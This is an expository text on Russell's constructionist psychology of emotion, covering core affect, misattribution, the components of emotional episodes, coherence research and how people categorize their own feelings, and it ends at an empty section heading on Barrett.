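If people used their current feelings to judge everything, a bad mood would make a favorite restaurant seem terrible. Russell's *substitution hypothesis* is that people use current core affect to judge an object's affective quality in proportion to how uncertain they are about that quality. He gives no formula, but a weighted average is a simple way to express the idea:

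estimate = (1 − w) × stored knowledge + w × current feeling

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and increases with uncertainty. Suppose a diner's mood is −2 on a scale from −5 to 5. A favorite restaurant has a stored value of 3 and a weight of 0.1, so the estimate is 2.5 and the mood has little effect. An unfamiliar restaurant has a neutral stored value of 0 and a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is −1.

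The hypothesis explains why judgments of the Chinese characters are so easy to influence, since participants know nothing about the characters. Schwarz reports that people with expertise in a subject rely less on their feelings when they judge it. The hypothesis may also explain why mood has so little effect on life satisfaction, since most people know a good deal about their own lives. Michael Eid and Ed Diener found in 2004 that people's moods varied considerably over three months but their satisfaction with life did not.

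The reasoning is circular if researchers infer that people were uncertain from the fact that mood influenced them, because no result could then count against the hypothesis. They would have to measure uncertainty first and then check whether the influence of mood increases with it. To test whether the influence is "in proportion", as Russell puts it, they would need several levels of uncertainty, not just a comparison of experts with beginners.

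Besides uncertainty, the kind of judgment affects how much influence mood has. According to Schwarz, mood matters more when people choose for themselves than when they choose for others, and when they judge how enjoyable an activity is rather than how useful. Its effect also depends on the question people are asking. Leonard Martin and colleagues had happy and sad people list birds. Happy people stopped sooner than sad people when the question was whether they were satisfied with their list, but continued for longer when it was whether they were enjoying the task. They seem to have taken their good mood as a yes to either question, which gave them a reason to stop in the first case and to continue in the second.

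Moods can even push judgments in the opposite direction. The review *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people rated funny film clips more highly after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. In another, students in an unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives but more satisfied with their housing, presumably because their own rooms seemed good by comparison. A weighted average cannot produce such contrasts, so the substitution hypothesis describes only part of how feelings affect judgment.

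### Are some feelings about things from the start?

Many philosophers would deny that a feeling begins without an object and acquires one later. Peter Goldie argued in 2000 that theories of this kind wrongly treat feeling as an extra added to a thought. Someone who has always known that ice is slippery may see it quite differently after a bad fall. For Goldie, this person's dread is itself a way of being aware of the ice, not an unpleasant sensation added to the old thought. He called this kind of awareness "feeling towards". Some philosophers extend this to moods and hold that a gloomy person's feeling is about the world in general.

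Russell agrees that dread of the ice does not feel like two things joined together, but he replies that separate processes can produce an experience that seems simple. For example, people see depth directly, although the brain works it out partly from differences between two flat images. How the dread feels therefore cannot show whether attribution took place.

Misattribution does not settle the matter either. When the woman who drank too much coffee becomes tense about her email, Russell can say that her existing feeling acquired an object, while Goldie could say that a new feeling, directed at the email, replaced a vague unease. The evidence for misattribution is also strongest for moods and general arousal. Schwarz and Clore point out that specific emotions already include a judgment about their source, since people are angry about something in particular, so people are less likely to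 misattribute them. A defender of Goldie can take this as a sign that anger, unlike a mood, has its object from the beginning.

Core affect can probably exist without an object. Russell's best evidence for this is still the person who wakes up feeling wretched and has no idea why. Describing the feeling as being about everything adds little, since the person may have no complaint about the world at all. Such cases do not show that the displeasure within fear or anger is the same kind of state. Russell assumes that it is because this makes the theory simpler.

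Another objection is to the definition itself. Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished the object of fear from its cause, whereas Russell defines the object as whatever the person believes is causing the feeling. Suppose the woman realizes that coffee has made her jittery. She now meets all three conditions for attributed affect, with the coffee as the object, but she is not jittery *about* the coffee. She may also know that the coffee caused her feeling and still be annoyed at the email.

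Russell can explain why someone dreads next week's exam today, even though a future event cannot cause a present feeling. He defines an object as something in the person's mind, and the thought of the exam exists today. The coffee example is harder for him to explain. It suggests that a feeling is about an object only when the person takes the feeling to be a response to what the object is like, such as the email's rudeness, and not just an effect of the object. Russell could add this requirement without changing much else in his theory. It would explain why blaming a room or a pill makes a feeling seem irrelevant to other things instead of giving people strong opinions about rooms and pills.

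### Misattribution in everyday life

Russell left open how often people misattribute their feelings outside the laboratory, but he suspected that attribution usually works well there. Experimenters create the conditions for mistakes by hiding the real cause of a feeling or drawing attention away from it, supplying something else to judge, and asking for that judgment straight away. In everyday life, the thing a person is attending to is often the cause. Schwarz makes a similar point against critics who regard the use of feelings as a source of error. Researchers study irrelevant feelings because these are easy to separate from the facts about an object, but a feeling that the object produced is useful information about it.

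Everyday habits such as labeling one's feelings may also prevent misattribution. Dacher Keltner and colleagues found in 1993 that asking people to label their feelings with specific emotion words stopped those feelings from influencing unrelated judgments. Schwarz suggests that labeling led people to think about what had caused the feelings.

Evidence from real decisions is hard to interpret. David Hirshleifer and Tyler Shumway reported in 2003 that stock markets in 26 countries were more likely to rise when the sun was shining in the city with the main exchange. Perhaps traders mistook a good mood for confidence in the economy, but Hirshleifer and Shumway did not measure traders' moods or ask them what they thought had caused those moods. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) found that putting people in a good or bad mood had little or no effect on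 most of their reports about their work, health and personality. A few answers, such as those about job satisfaction, may have changed, but with so many tests, some of these differences could be due to chance.

People cannot judge from experience how often they misattribute their feelings, because they do not know when they have done it. Schwarz (2009), in *Incidental feelings*, admits that gloomy skies still fool him some 25 years after the weather study. To measure how common these mistakes are, researchers would have to control a cause of feeling in daily life, for instance by giving volunteers ordinary coffee on some days and decaffeinated coffee on others without telling them which. They could then ask the volunteers several times a day how they felt and why, and count how often the volunteers attributed the effects of caffeine to something else, such as a colleague or a train.

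## The emotional episode as an assembly of components

Alice's distress about the bear is an attributed affect, but so is discomfort in the heat. A full episode of fear contains more than attributed affect. Russell lists ten components of a prototypical emotional episode and explains each one without citing fear as its cause.

### Ten components of Alice's fear

The first four components are the *antecedent event* (the bear's arrival), the *affective quality* Alice perceives in the bear, the change in her *core affect*, and the *attribution* of that change to the bear. Russell explains these steps by perception, the many causes of core affect, and the ordinary process of working out what caused what.

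Alice's *appraisal* of the bear continues throughout the episode. Russell regards appraisal as ordinary thinking about an object, and it can build on earlier thinking. For example, someone who hears that a dying relative has gotten worse already knows what the news means.

*Instrumental action* is action directed at the object, in this case Alice running away from the bear. Russell borrows George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram's 1960 account of behavior, in which every action consists of smaller actions, down to single muscle contractions. Some of the smaller actions, such as coordinating the legs in running, are automatic or inherited. But Russell doubts that evolution could have prepared the whole flight, since Alice has to fit it to the place and the bear. Core affect contributes only readiness for vigorous action and a sense of how serious the problem is.

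Alice may feel that she never decided to run. Russell explains this with an analysis by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, who proposed that an action feels deliberate if the thought of it comes first, such thoughts routinely precede such actions, and nothing else seems to be the cause. Alice runs almost as soon as she thinks of it, she has no routine of running from bears, and the bear is an obvious cause. Her flight can therefore feel involuntary even if her brain produces it the same way as any other action.

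*Bodily and facial changes*, such as Alice's racing heart, come partly from core affect and partly from action. Russell told Scarantino that the wide eyes of a "fear expression" may occur only when the danger is something to look at. Smiles may have a similar explanation. José Miguel Fernández-Dols and María Angeles Ruiz-Belda found that Olympic gold medalists, though presumably very happy, smiled mainly when acknowledging other people. Researchers separately dispute whether each emotion has its own bodily signature.

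Alice also has *other conscious experiences*, such as urgency, confusion and disbelief. Russell treats these as judgments about her thinking, which feel emotional because core affect accompanies them. If she categorizes her state as fear, she has an *emotional meta-experience*, and *emotion regulation* may follow. For example, she may think that she ought to be braver and try to look calm in front of the hiker behind her. Unlike affect regulation, emotion regulation requires her to see herself as afraid.

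### Fear with parts missing or out of order

People often feel fear without running away, as when someone afraid of failing an exam studies. They also run from things they do not fear, such as boring company or temptation. Russell points out that laboratory experiments can exaggerate the link between fear and flight, because the animal sometimes has no other way to deal with the threat. Animals with more options may explore the thing that frightens them, and a flock of birds may mob a predator.

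A person on a roller coaster may be highly aroused and call the experience fear while enjoying it. Some people respond calmly to serious danger, and others feel extreme distress only when their attempts to cope fail. Alice routinely notices hazards on the highway and steers around them without necessarily feeling fear. She appraises danger and avoids it, but hardly any of the other components are present.

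Distress can also come before its object. The man who came home upset from a meeting with his manager was already distressed when he saw his noisy child. A flow chart running from event to appraisal to feeling to action would wrongly place his distress after his appraisal of the child's noise.

Russell gives the components no fixed order for this reason, and also because they are continuing processes that overlap. Alice's appraisal changes if the bear stops, and her core affect keeps changing while she runs. Her core affect may begin to change before she consciously sees the bear, and so influence how she interprets it. Russell acknowledged in 2003 that nobody had tested this last suggestion directly.

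These cases are also why Russell regards no single component as necessary for fear, not even unpleasant arousal, although he calls fears without it mediocre or borderline examples (Russell, 2009). Someone who enjoys a roller coaster still has core affect, but not the kind that usually accompanies fear.

The cases show more about the word "fear" than about the mind. A critic could set aside the roller coaster and the exam and propose that a single mechanism produces the remaining fears. A varied category can still contain a group that belongs together, as the everyday category "fish" did when it included whales. To answer this critic, Russell needs evidence about how the components behave in clear cases of emotion.

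### Patterns without a packaging mechanism

Russell compares emotional episodes to hands of poker. Some hands contain a pair, a straight or a flush, but the deck has no mechanism for producing flushes. Each card is dealt in the ordinary way, and players recognize the patterns that have names in the game. Other patterns, such as a hand of only prime numbers, usually go unnoticed. Another card game may have names for different patterns, just as different languages have words for somewhat different emotions.

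In the same way, Russell sees no need for a further mechanism to combine the components of Alice's fear. Someone who asks whether the components of fear belong together will probably think of the bear, where they all occur, rather than the exam or the share prices. Russell told Scarantino that the impression that the components are strongly linked may come from comparing extreme fear with serenity, two states that differ in nearly every component.

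Russell admits that the card analogy is too extreme, because the components of an episode influence one another, unlike the cards in a fair game. Running, for example, makes the heart beat faster. Emotional meta-experience also depends on the other components, because it is a perception of them.

This caveat matters because the poker argument depends on the cards being independent. A flush occurs in about one in 500 five-card hands. If players saw one in every five hands, they would suspect the dealer of cheating. To apply the same test to fear, researchers would need to compare how often the full pattern occurs with how often the separate components and the known links between them would produce it. Russell says prototypical episodes are rare, but he does not make this comparison.

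### How closely the components go together

Researchers call the tendency of feelings, behavior and bodily changes to rise and fall together *coherence*. They often express it as shared variance, which is the square of a correlation. Russell quotes Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang, who say that when people face something they say they fear, their reported distress, avoidance and bodily arousal seldom share more than 10 to 15 percent of their variance, or correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Anger is also loosely connected to attack. In a 1982 study by James Averill, angry people were physically aggressive only 10 percent of the time and verbally aggressive about half the time.

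Surprise, which Rainer Reisenzein (2006) considers as good an example of a basic emotion as one can find, provides a useful test. In an experiment published in 2000, he used a computerized quiz to surprise people and measured how unexpected an event was by their own earlier estimates, how surprised they felt, how much they slowed down on a second task, and whether their faces showed surprise. He compared each person's responses from one event to the next to avoid technical problems that might have weakened earlier correlations.

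Unexpectedness and felt surprise correlated at 0.78, so they shared 61 percent of their variance. The other correlations were much lower. Felt surprise and facial expression correlated at 0.46 (21 percent), and slowing down and facial expression at only 0.19 (about 4 percent). Other studies of faces have had similar results. According to Schuetzwohl and Reisenzein, the expected expressions are often absent, and those that do occur are more often partial than complete.

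Comparisons between people can hide coherence among the components of an emotion. If the most amused person in a room has an unexpressive face, amusement and smiling may seem unrelated across the group, even though everyone smiles more at the moments they find funniest. Researchers can avoid this problem by following each person over time.

In *The tie that binds*, Mauss, Levenson and colleagues (2005) measured how closely feelings and behavior moved together in 59 female students as they responded to a film clip with an amusing scene, a sad scene and a second amusing scene. The students used a rating dial to report their feelings from moment to moment, and trained observers rated their behavior in the same way. The researchers calculated a correlation for each student, allowing one response to lag behind the other by up to ten seconds. Feelings and visible behavior correlated at an average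 of 0.73 for amusement and 0.74 for sadness.

Physiological responses correlated less closely with feelings. Skin conductance correlated at 0.51 with amusement and −0.39 with sadness. A combined measure of heart and blood-vessel activity correlated at 0.22 with amusement and not at all with sadness.

*Coherence of emotional response systems* (Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine studies that followed people in this way. One of them, by Felicia Zerwas and colleagues (2023), recruited 160 women, who watched a film and gave a stressful speech. The table shows the average correlations between how positive the women felt and their other responses.

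| Response | During the film | During the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Visible behavior | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Skin conductance | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| Time between heartbeats | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Heart rate variability | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The women also differed greatly from one another. During the film, the correlation between feeling and behavior ranged from −0.72 to 0.92.

Coherence was low in conversation too. Emily Butler and colleagues (2014) had 186 women discuss an unpleasant film with a stranger. Feelings correlated at about 0.13 with behavior and 0.09 with bodily measures. The researchers told some of the women to hide their feelings or think about the film differently, and hiding feelings lowered several of the correlations. But all of these averages are low for responses that are supposed to belong to one package.

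Some of the higher correlations for bodily responses are probably inflated. For each person, researchers calculate a correlation at every possible lag and keep the largest. Several teams also ignored whether it was positive or negative, and this kind of search will find some correlation even between unrelated measures. Constantinou and colleagues (2023) used this method for heart rate in 79 students in Cyprus. The correlation with feeling was 0.32 during pleasant clips and 0.27 during unpleasant ones, but also 0.30 during neutral ones. The figures for visible behavior in the 2005 study are more trustworthy because that team kept each correlation's sign, so chance results would tend to cancel out.

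Russell generally predicts low correlations, except that emotional meta-experience should correlate with the components people use to categorize themselves. He can therefore accept the high correlation between unexpectedness and felt surprise, and perhaps those for amusement and sadness, since the students were rating specific emotions. But he does not say how low the other correlations must be, so his prediction has the same fault he found in the claim about disgust and wrinkled noses.

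### Intensity and measurement

Defenders of the traditional view reply that weak coherence may result from weak emotions and poor measurement. If an inner mechanism coordinates the components, they should correlate more strongly when it is more active, and a mildly amusing film may barely activate it. Measurement error also lowers correlations. Two components that truly correlate at 0.8 will appear to correlate at 0.4 if each measure has a reliability of 0.5.

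The evidence on whether coherence increases with intensity is mixed. In the 2005 study, Mauss and colleagues found greater coherence in people who felt more intense amusement, but not in people who felt more intense sadness. Lohani and colleagues (2018) showed a sad film to 120 adults and found that the peak intensity of their sadness made no difference to coherence. The students in Cyprus, however, showed a much closer link between displeasure and frown muscle activity during unpleasant clips than during neutral ones.

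A constructionist can explain such increases without an inner mechanism. Extreme situations place more demands on a person, as when a charging bear requires attention, energy and movement all at once. A correlation can also rise simply because the intensity of an emotion varies more. Suppose that smiling increases by one point for each point of amusement, and that unrelated influences on smiling have a standard deviation of two points. If amusement has a standard deviation of one point during a dull clip, its correlation with smiling will be 0.45. If it has a standard deviation of three points during a very funny clip, the correlation will be 0.83, even though amusement has the same effect on smiling in both clips. Researchers who want to show that intensity strengthens coherence therefore have to compare the size of this effect as well as the correlations.

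The objection about measurement is stronger against the early studies, because close tracking over time did reveal strong links between feeling and visible behavior. But better methods have not raised all the correlations. In the study by Zerwas and colleagues, skin conductance followed feelings during the film but the time between heartbeats did not, even though instruments can measure heartbeats precisely. Breathing, posture and movement also affect the heart. A traditional theorist can call these influences noise, but for Russell they are among the normal causes of heart activity, and they explain why coherence is low.

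### Does co-occurrence need a common cause?

Even moderate coherence needs an explanation. When several responses repeatedly occur together, a natural explanation is that one mechanism produces them all. In Horstmann's (2006) account of surprise, for example, a detector responds to a suitable event and activates a response program, which then changes the person's body, behavior, thoughts and conscious experience.

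Constructionists reply that the common cause may be the situation. The psychologist James Coan gives the example of a bear charging at someone in the wild, who has to get away and whose body has to supply energy for the escape. Someone who fears bears and sees one in a zoo may feel afraid with little bodily arousal and no attempt to escape, because there is no need to flee. Dangers that require flight often also require alertness and a warning to others, so these responses will tend to occur together even if each has its own cause.

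Coan's example does not distinguish between the theories, since a traditional theorist can say that the fear mechanism is less active at the zoo. The film experiments have a similar limitation, because an amusing scene may make people both feel amused and smile. A high correlation between the two therefore does not show that an inner state of amusement produced both. Researchers could subtract the average viewer's amusement and smiling at each moment and test whether the remaining differences are correlated. If people who are unusually amused at a given moment also smile unusually broadly, the shared film cannot be the whole explanation.

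Even that result could arise without a mechanism specific to amusement, because someone who understands a joke better than other viewers may both enjoy it more and smile more. Core affect could also produce coherence, since it can influence several components at once. But it is part of every kind of episode, so it cannot explain a pattern found only in fear. Evidence for a fear mechanism would have to show that the components of fear remain linked after researchers control for the situation, the person's appraisal of it, core affect and the components' effects on one another.

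Weak coherence counts against a rigid package whose parts always appear together, but it does not rule out a more flexible mechanism. Although Reisenzein found mostly low to moderate correlations, Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012) argue in *Surprise* that surprise has an underlying evolved mechanism, which detects a mismatch between what people expect and what they learn and starts the processes that help them adapt. Such a mechanism could produce weak correlations if each response also depended on other conditions. Paul Ekman, a leading basic emotion theorist, also expected only some coherence and large differences between people.

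Some traditional theorists also argue that evolution favored coherence because it helps people deal with challenges. There is a little evidence of a benefit. Zerwas and colleagues found that women whose behavior matched their feelings more closely during the film reported greater well-being six months later (r = 0.27). They found no such relation for coherence between feelings and bodily measures, or for coherence during the speech. Mauss and colleagues suggest in their review that visible emotions help people communicate, which would be useful whether or not a single mechanism produced them.

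Russell's remaining argument is parsimony. If ordinary processes can explain emotional episodes, psychologists should not add a fear mechanism without compelling evidence. It is reasonable to ask this of his opponents, but his own account is not yet complete enough to fully claim to be simpler. He replaces one proposed cause with many separate ones, and he leaves much of the detail about how people choose and carry out actions to other branches of psychology.

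Agnes Moors tried to fill part of this gap in 2017 by combining Russell's account with her own version of appraisal theory. *The CODA Model* (Lennie and Eerola, 2022) explains that in her theory each appraisal directly influences other components, rather than appraisals forming a fixed pattern for each emotion. An event that conflicts with a person's goals, for example, would produce a tendency to avoid it.

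## Emotional meta-experience: perceiving oneself as afraid or angry

Alice can run from the bear without thinking of herself as afraid. If she feels specifically afraid, and not just bad and agitated, she has an emotional meta-experience. Russell describes this as perceiving a strong resemblance between one's current state, as far as one knows it, and the script for fear. Alice does not have to put this perception into words, and it can be wrong.

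Russell calls emotional meta-experience a perception because it depends on evidence and interpretation, like seeing that the animal on the path is a bear. The evidence includes Alice's core affect, the sensations in her body, her thoughts and actions, and how dangerous the bear seems. Her brain combines all this with what she knows about fear, and she notices only the result. Russell thinks there is no state of fear for her to find by looking inward. People can perceive the same state of their own in different ways, just as they can see one object as a table, an altar or firewood, depending on their categories and purposes.

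Russell calls the experience "meta" because most of this evidence is already conscious. He borrows the psychologist G. William Farthing's distinction between *primary consciousness*, which consists of direct experiences such as feeling bad or seeing a bear, and *secondary consciousness*, which is awareness of those experiences. Russell places core affect in primary consciousness and feeling afraid in secondary consciousness. He presumes that toddlers and other animals can have the rest of an emotional episode without emotional meta-experience.

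In ordinary English, "feeling afraid" can also describe someone who doesn't perceive themselves as afraid. Lindquist and Barrett, in *Constructing Emotion* (2008), distinguish self-focused fear ("I am afraid") from world-focused fear, in which the surroundings seem threatening. Someone absorbed in escaping may have only world-focused fear. In Russell's terms, that person has appraised a danger and attributed their distress to it, but has had no emotional meta-experience.

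### Is feeling afraid like seeing red?

*Nativists* hold that each basic emotion comes with its own inborn feeling. They compare fear and anger to the sensations of red and green, which are simple and universal and cannot be broken down into other experiences. Just as someone with no word for red can still see it, a baby could feel angry long before learning what anger is. In Farthing's terms, nativists place feeling angry in primary consciousness.

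Common sense favors this view, since fear and anger feel different and neither feels like a conclusion. The view also has an evolutionary rationale. *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories* (Moors, 2017) describes the theory that people evolved a separate program for each basic emotion, such as fear for protection and anger for removing obstacles. Each program produces an experience, bodily changes, and a tendency to act.

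Epilepsy provides some of the best evidence for nativism. In 1956 the neurologist Denis Williams described 100 patients who had an emotion as part of their seizures. Sixty-one felt fear, and the others reported depression, pleasure or displeasure. If a seizure produced only unpleasant arousal, one might expect some patients to call it anger, but none did. A constructionist can reply that the script for anger normally includes someone who has done something wrong, and a seizure involves no such person. Many of these patients also have bodily sensations, such as a pounding heart, that fit the script for fear.

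Russell's main objection is that nobody can say how many of these inborn feelings there are. English has hundreds of emotion words, and other languages divide emotions differently. Silvan Tomkins and Carroll Izard limited the number to one feeling for each basic emotion, but the list of basic emotions keeps changing. According to Moors, researchers have proposed adding contempt, pride, shame, awe and love to an original six. This objection is not decisive. Scientists long disagreed about whether umami was a basic taste, but their disagreement did not make sweetness a matter of interpretation.

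Russell also cites a 1992 study by Robert Levenson and colleagues in which Minangkabau men in Sumatra moved their facial muscles, one at a time, into expressions that Americans connect with particular emotions. Their bodies responded much as Americans' had, but they were less likely than Americans to say they felt an emotion. Russell concludes that people can interpret the same state as emotional or not. A nativist can answer that posing a face does not produce the real emotion, so there was no feeling for the Minangkabau to report.

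Constructionists can accept that fear and anger feel different. An angry person has different thoughts and urges from a frightened one, and these may be enough to explain the difference. To refute constructionists, nativists would need to show that fear and anger still feel different when core affect, bodily sensations, thoughts and urges are all the same.

### What makes a self-description wrong?

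If sadness and jealousy are not inner entities, it is less obvious what people are mistaken about when they misdescribe their own emotions.

The Tahitian language has no word for "sad". In 1973 the anthropologist Robert Levy described a Tahitian man whose wife and children had left him to live on another island. The man felt "not good" and "without energy". Levy thought he was sad about losing his family, but the man saw no connection between their departure and how he felt. He believed he was ill and looked for medicine.

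The man was presumably right about his core affect, which was unpleasant and low in arousal. By calling himself ill, he also made a claim about its cause. If his family's departure caused the feeling, this was a misattribution, like blaming a colleague for the effects of coffee. It would help to know whether the feeling began when they left and whether it would have lifted if they had returned. He may also have been ill, since infections make people listless.

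He did not, however, deny being sad. Levy noticed that the man's condition resembled the English script for sadness. The man had no such script, so he could not notice the resemblance, but he said nothing false by overlooking it. His condition also fit the script imperfectly, because he did not connect his feelings with his loss.

A nativist would say that the man was sad but had no name for it. Levy's observations fit either interpretation, and Russell calls the evidence anecdotal. Similar cases may be common. *A two-tier model of abduction* (2025) cites research suggesting that people in East Asian cultures tend to express distress through bodily symptoms more than Westerners do. But what people tell others about their distress may depend on what they expect others to take seriously.

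Russell's other example is a jealous person who sincerely denies feeling jealous. Suppose a man at a party watches his partner talk to an attractive stranger, interrupts them twice and criticizes the stranger all the way home. He is right if he means only that he had no emotional meta-experience of jealousy, that is, he did not perceive himself as jealous. But he is wrong to deny that he was jealous at all if his distress, its cause and his behavior fit the script for jealousy closely enough. His partner can point to the interruptions and the criticism without claiming to have detected anything hidden inside him. Unlike the Tahitian man, he knows the concept of jealousy and accepts the standard by which she judges him.

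He could still be right, because if he was irritable only from sleeping badly, an important part of the script for jealousy is missing. And if he had just been a little quiet at the party, his friends might disagree about whether he was jealous even if they knew every detail of his evening. Russell's account allows that such cases have no correct answer. A nativist would expect one, since on that view the feeling of jealousy either occurred or did not.

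### Russell's four predictions

In 2003 Russell admitted that evidence about emotional meta-experience was scarce and derived four predictions from his account.

Russell predicted that people interpret themselves as afraid only after other components of the episode have occurred, and that they sometimes make up explanations for their states. He drew on Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Gazzaniga changed a patient's mood by giving information only to the right hemisphere. The patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, then produced a made-up explanation that fit the mood. This case shows that people can confidently invent causes for how they feel, but it provides little evidence about when they classify a feeling as fear. That step is difficult to time because asking people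 whether they are afraid may prompt them to categorize themselves.

Russell also expected people to use every available source of information about themselves, including their faces, voices and posture, and each source to have only a small effect. Later experiments fit this well. In a 2022 study of 3,878 people in 19 countries by Nicholas Coles and colleagues, people who copied a smile from a photograph, or moved their facial muscles into one, reported slightly more happiness than people who kept a neutral face. Holding a pen in the teeth, a famous older method of producing a smile, had no clear effect. In 2016 Jean-Julien Aucouturier and colleagues had people read aloud while a computer gradually made their voices sound happier or sadder in their headphones. Most did not notice the change, but their moods shifted in the same direction.

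Sources of feedback may also add up. In 1999, William Flack and colleagues found that a facial expression and a matching posture together affected feelings more than either did alone. But a smile could make people feel more pleasant without changing how they categorize themselves, and a happiness rating does not distinguish feeling pleasant from categorizing oneself as happy.

The third prediction is that people use core affect as part of the evidence when they categorize themselves as afraid or angry. Reports of core affect correlate strongly with reports of specific emotions, but this is partly because "afraid" usually implies feeling bad. Some experiments had suggested that arousal contributes to self-perception, but Russell pointed out that comparable evidence for pleasure and displeasure was missing.

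Lindquist and Barrett varied both core affect and the emotion people had in mind. They showed 108 students a photograph of two men, one looking mildly frightened and the other mildly angry. Some students told a story about the frightened man and some about the angry one. Others saw a cropped version and made up a conversation about trees. The students then listened to music while imagining a scene that made them feel either unpleasant and highly aroused, or neutral. Finally, they said which of 50 risky activities, such as binge drinking, they would be likely to do. The table shows the average number they chose.

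| Story | Unpleasant, aroused state | Neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| Frightened man | 20.50 | 23.61 |
| Angry man | 26.16 | 21.72 |
| Conversation about trees | 25.72 | 22.56 |

As Lindquist and Barrett had predicted, students who felt bad after thinking about fear accepted the fewest risks. A planned comparison of this group with the others was significant, although the broader test of whether the story changed the effect of mood narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.058). But these students accepted only about two fewer risks than students in a neutral state who had talked about trees. Much of the contrast came from the other two groups in an unpleasant state, who accepted three or four more risks than their neutral counterparts. Lindquist and Barrett had not predicted this increase. With about 18 students per group, the result needs replication.

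Lindquist and Barrett deliberately did not ask whether the students felt afraid, because a story about fear might have prompted them to choose that word. The experiment therefore measured how dangerous the world seemed to them, not whether they perceived themselves as afraid. It also changed valence and arousal together, so it could not provide the evidence Russell lacked.

In 2019, Jennifer MacCormack and Lindquist had more than 200 students arrive hungry or full, then gave them a tedious computer task that crashed just before the end. Hungry students reported more emotions such as hate, unless they had earlier spent time thinking about emotions. Perhaps those who had done so recognized their bad feeling as hunger. This is reasonable evidence that unpleasant core affect from one source can contribute to a specific emotion, though hunger changes more than valence.

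Russell's last prediction was that motives would bias how people see themselves. A man who thinks of himself as brave, for example, might see himself as prudent instead of afraid. To test this, researchers have to separate people who misperceive themselves from people who hide what they feel. Kirk Pierce and Dwight Kirkpatrick reported in 1992 that men admitted to more fear of rats, mice and roller coasters once they believed researchers could check their answers. These men seem to have known they were afraid and hidden it.

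Sincere misperception may occur in people called *repressors*. They report little anxiety and are keen to see themselves favorably, but their bodies often react strongly to stress. In 1999 Nazanin Derakshan and Michael Eysenck told repressors that a machine could detect lies. The repressors still reported little anxiety, so they apparently believed their own answers. The jealous man's denial could be similarly sincere, although the repressors' answers concerned anxiety in general rather than a particular episode.

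### People without the categories

If feeling afraid requires a category of fear, people who lack that category should not be able to feel specifically afraid. Young children offer one way to examine this. Sherri Widen and Russell showed preschoolers photographs of faces and asked how each person felt. Children usually used "happy" first, then added "angry" and "sad", and only later "scared", "surprised" and "disgusted". In another task, children had to put only angry faces into a box. The younger children kept out the happy faces but often included sad, frightened or disgusted ones.

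Russell told Scarantino that children's earliest concepts may distinguish only good feelings from bad ones, and that experience and some inborn readiness then divide them further. If so, two-year-olds could have episodes that adults recognize as fear and anger without perceiving the difference in themselves. But Widen and Russell studied how children classify other people's faces. A nativist can say that toddlers feel the two emotions distinctly but are slow to learn the words. Moors cites a similar experiment with adults, also about other people's emotions, in which participants found it harder to recognize an emotion in a face after repeating its name 30 times than after three.

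Children's reports of their own feelings show a less simple pattern. In 2018 Erik Nook and colleagues showed upsetting pictures to 143 people aged 5 to 25 and asked how strongly they felt each of several emotions. Children distinguished the emotions more sharply than adolescents did, apparently because children tended to report only one at a time. Russell could explain this as children choosing a single category while adolescents notice several resemblances. But he conceded to Scarantino that his claim about readiness and learning is compatible with any result.

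*Alexithymia* provides another test. The psychiatrist Peter Sifneos introduced the term, which means "no words for feelings", in the 1970s for people who have difficulty identifying and describing their emotions. Russell suggests that they may have the other components of an emotional episode without the meta-experience. Olivier Luminet and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2004. People with higher alexithymia scores reported weaker reactions to an emotional film, but their heart rates rose more. That same year, however, Serina Neumann and colleagues found that young women with higher scores had weaker bodily reactions when they remembered being angry. So some people with alexithymia may have milder emotional episodes as well as trouble recognizing them.

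Mismatches between bodily responses and reported feelings are also common in people without alexithymia. A better test would be whether people with alexithymia can reliably say how pleasant and how aroused they feel, but not whether they are sad, angry or afraid. Researchers usually identify these people with a questionnaire, which is a problem because answering it requires them to describe their own feelings about as well as anyone else.

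### What categorizing oneself is for

Russell faces an objection that critics also raised against James. If Alice can feel distress, blame the bear and run without perceiving herself as afraid, it is unclear why people evolved to perceive their own emotions.

Russell argues that putting an emotional episode into a category simplifies it. Such episodes often break a person's expectations and involve more detail than the person can keep in mind. By seeing herself as afraid, Alice combines the bear, her pounding heart and her flight into a single story that fits what she already knows about fear. She can also remember the episode alongside her other fears and learn from them together.

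Those episodes may have little in common. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) points out, for example, that fear of heights has different features from fear of spiders or of social encounters. A label can also distort memory. In a 2001 study by Jamin Halberstadt and Paula Niedenthal, people asked to explain why someone with an ambiguous expression was angry later remembered the face as angrier than it had been. People may similarly remember their own episodes as closer to the script than they were, which would make emotions seem more uniform than they are.

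According to *A two-tier model of abduction*, categorization is more urgent because people have to interpret a bodily surge as fear in a dark alley, or as anger in front of an audience, before they can flee or confront someone in time. In Russell's account, Alice's view of the bear and her options is enough to explain why she runs, and she can categorize herself as afraid later.

Categorizing oneself as afraid or angry also makes emotion regulation possible, because people can then compare their state with social standards. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called these standards "feeling rules", such as the rule that men should not be afraid. People may then try to change their core affect, their appraisal of the situation, their actions or their expressions. Russell distinguishes this from controlling the fear itself.

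Affect regulation requires no concept of any emotion, so even a fretful baby can do it by sucking its thumb. The same act can regulate either affect or emotion. Alice's evening brandy regulates her affect if she only wants to feel calmer, but it regulates her emotion if she drinks it because she has noticed her fear and thinks she ought to be braver.

Russell's definitions leave some cases unclear. In one place he defines emotion regulation as trying to change which emotion category one is in, and in another as self-control for various purposes, including how one appears to others. A waiter who hides his anger from a rude customer may know he is still angry, so he fits the broader definition but not the narrower one. Someone who feels bad about a photograph of an injury and imagines that the victim recovered is also hard to place. This person may not have identified the feeling as an emotion,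 which would rule out emotion regulation, but is reinterpreting the object of the feeling rather than directly changing core affect.

Studies of putting feelings into words suggest that categorizing an emotion can change the episode. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported in 2007 that the amygdala was less active when people chose an emotion word for an angry or frightened face than when they chose a name for the person. In 2012 Katharina Kircanski and colleagues asked 88 people who feared spiders to approach a live tarantula. A week later, those who had described their feelings aloud had smaller skin conductance responses to a tarantula than those who had used other strategies, but they did not report less fear. Nook and colleagues also found in 2021 that people were less successful at thinking differently about upsetting pictures if they had first named their emotion.

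### Where Barrett differs

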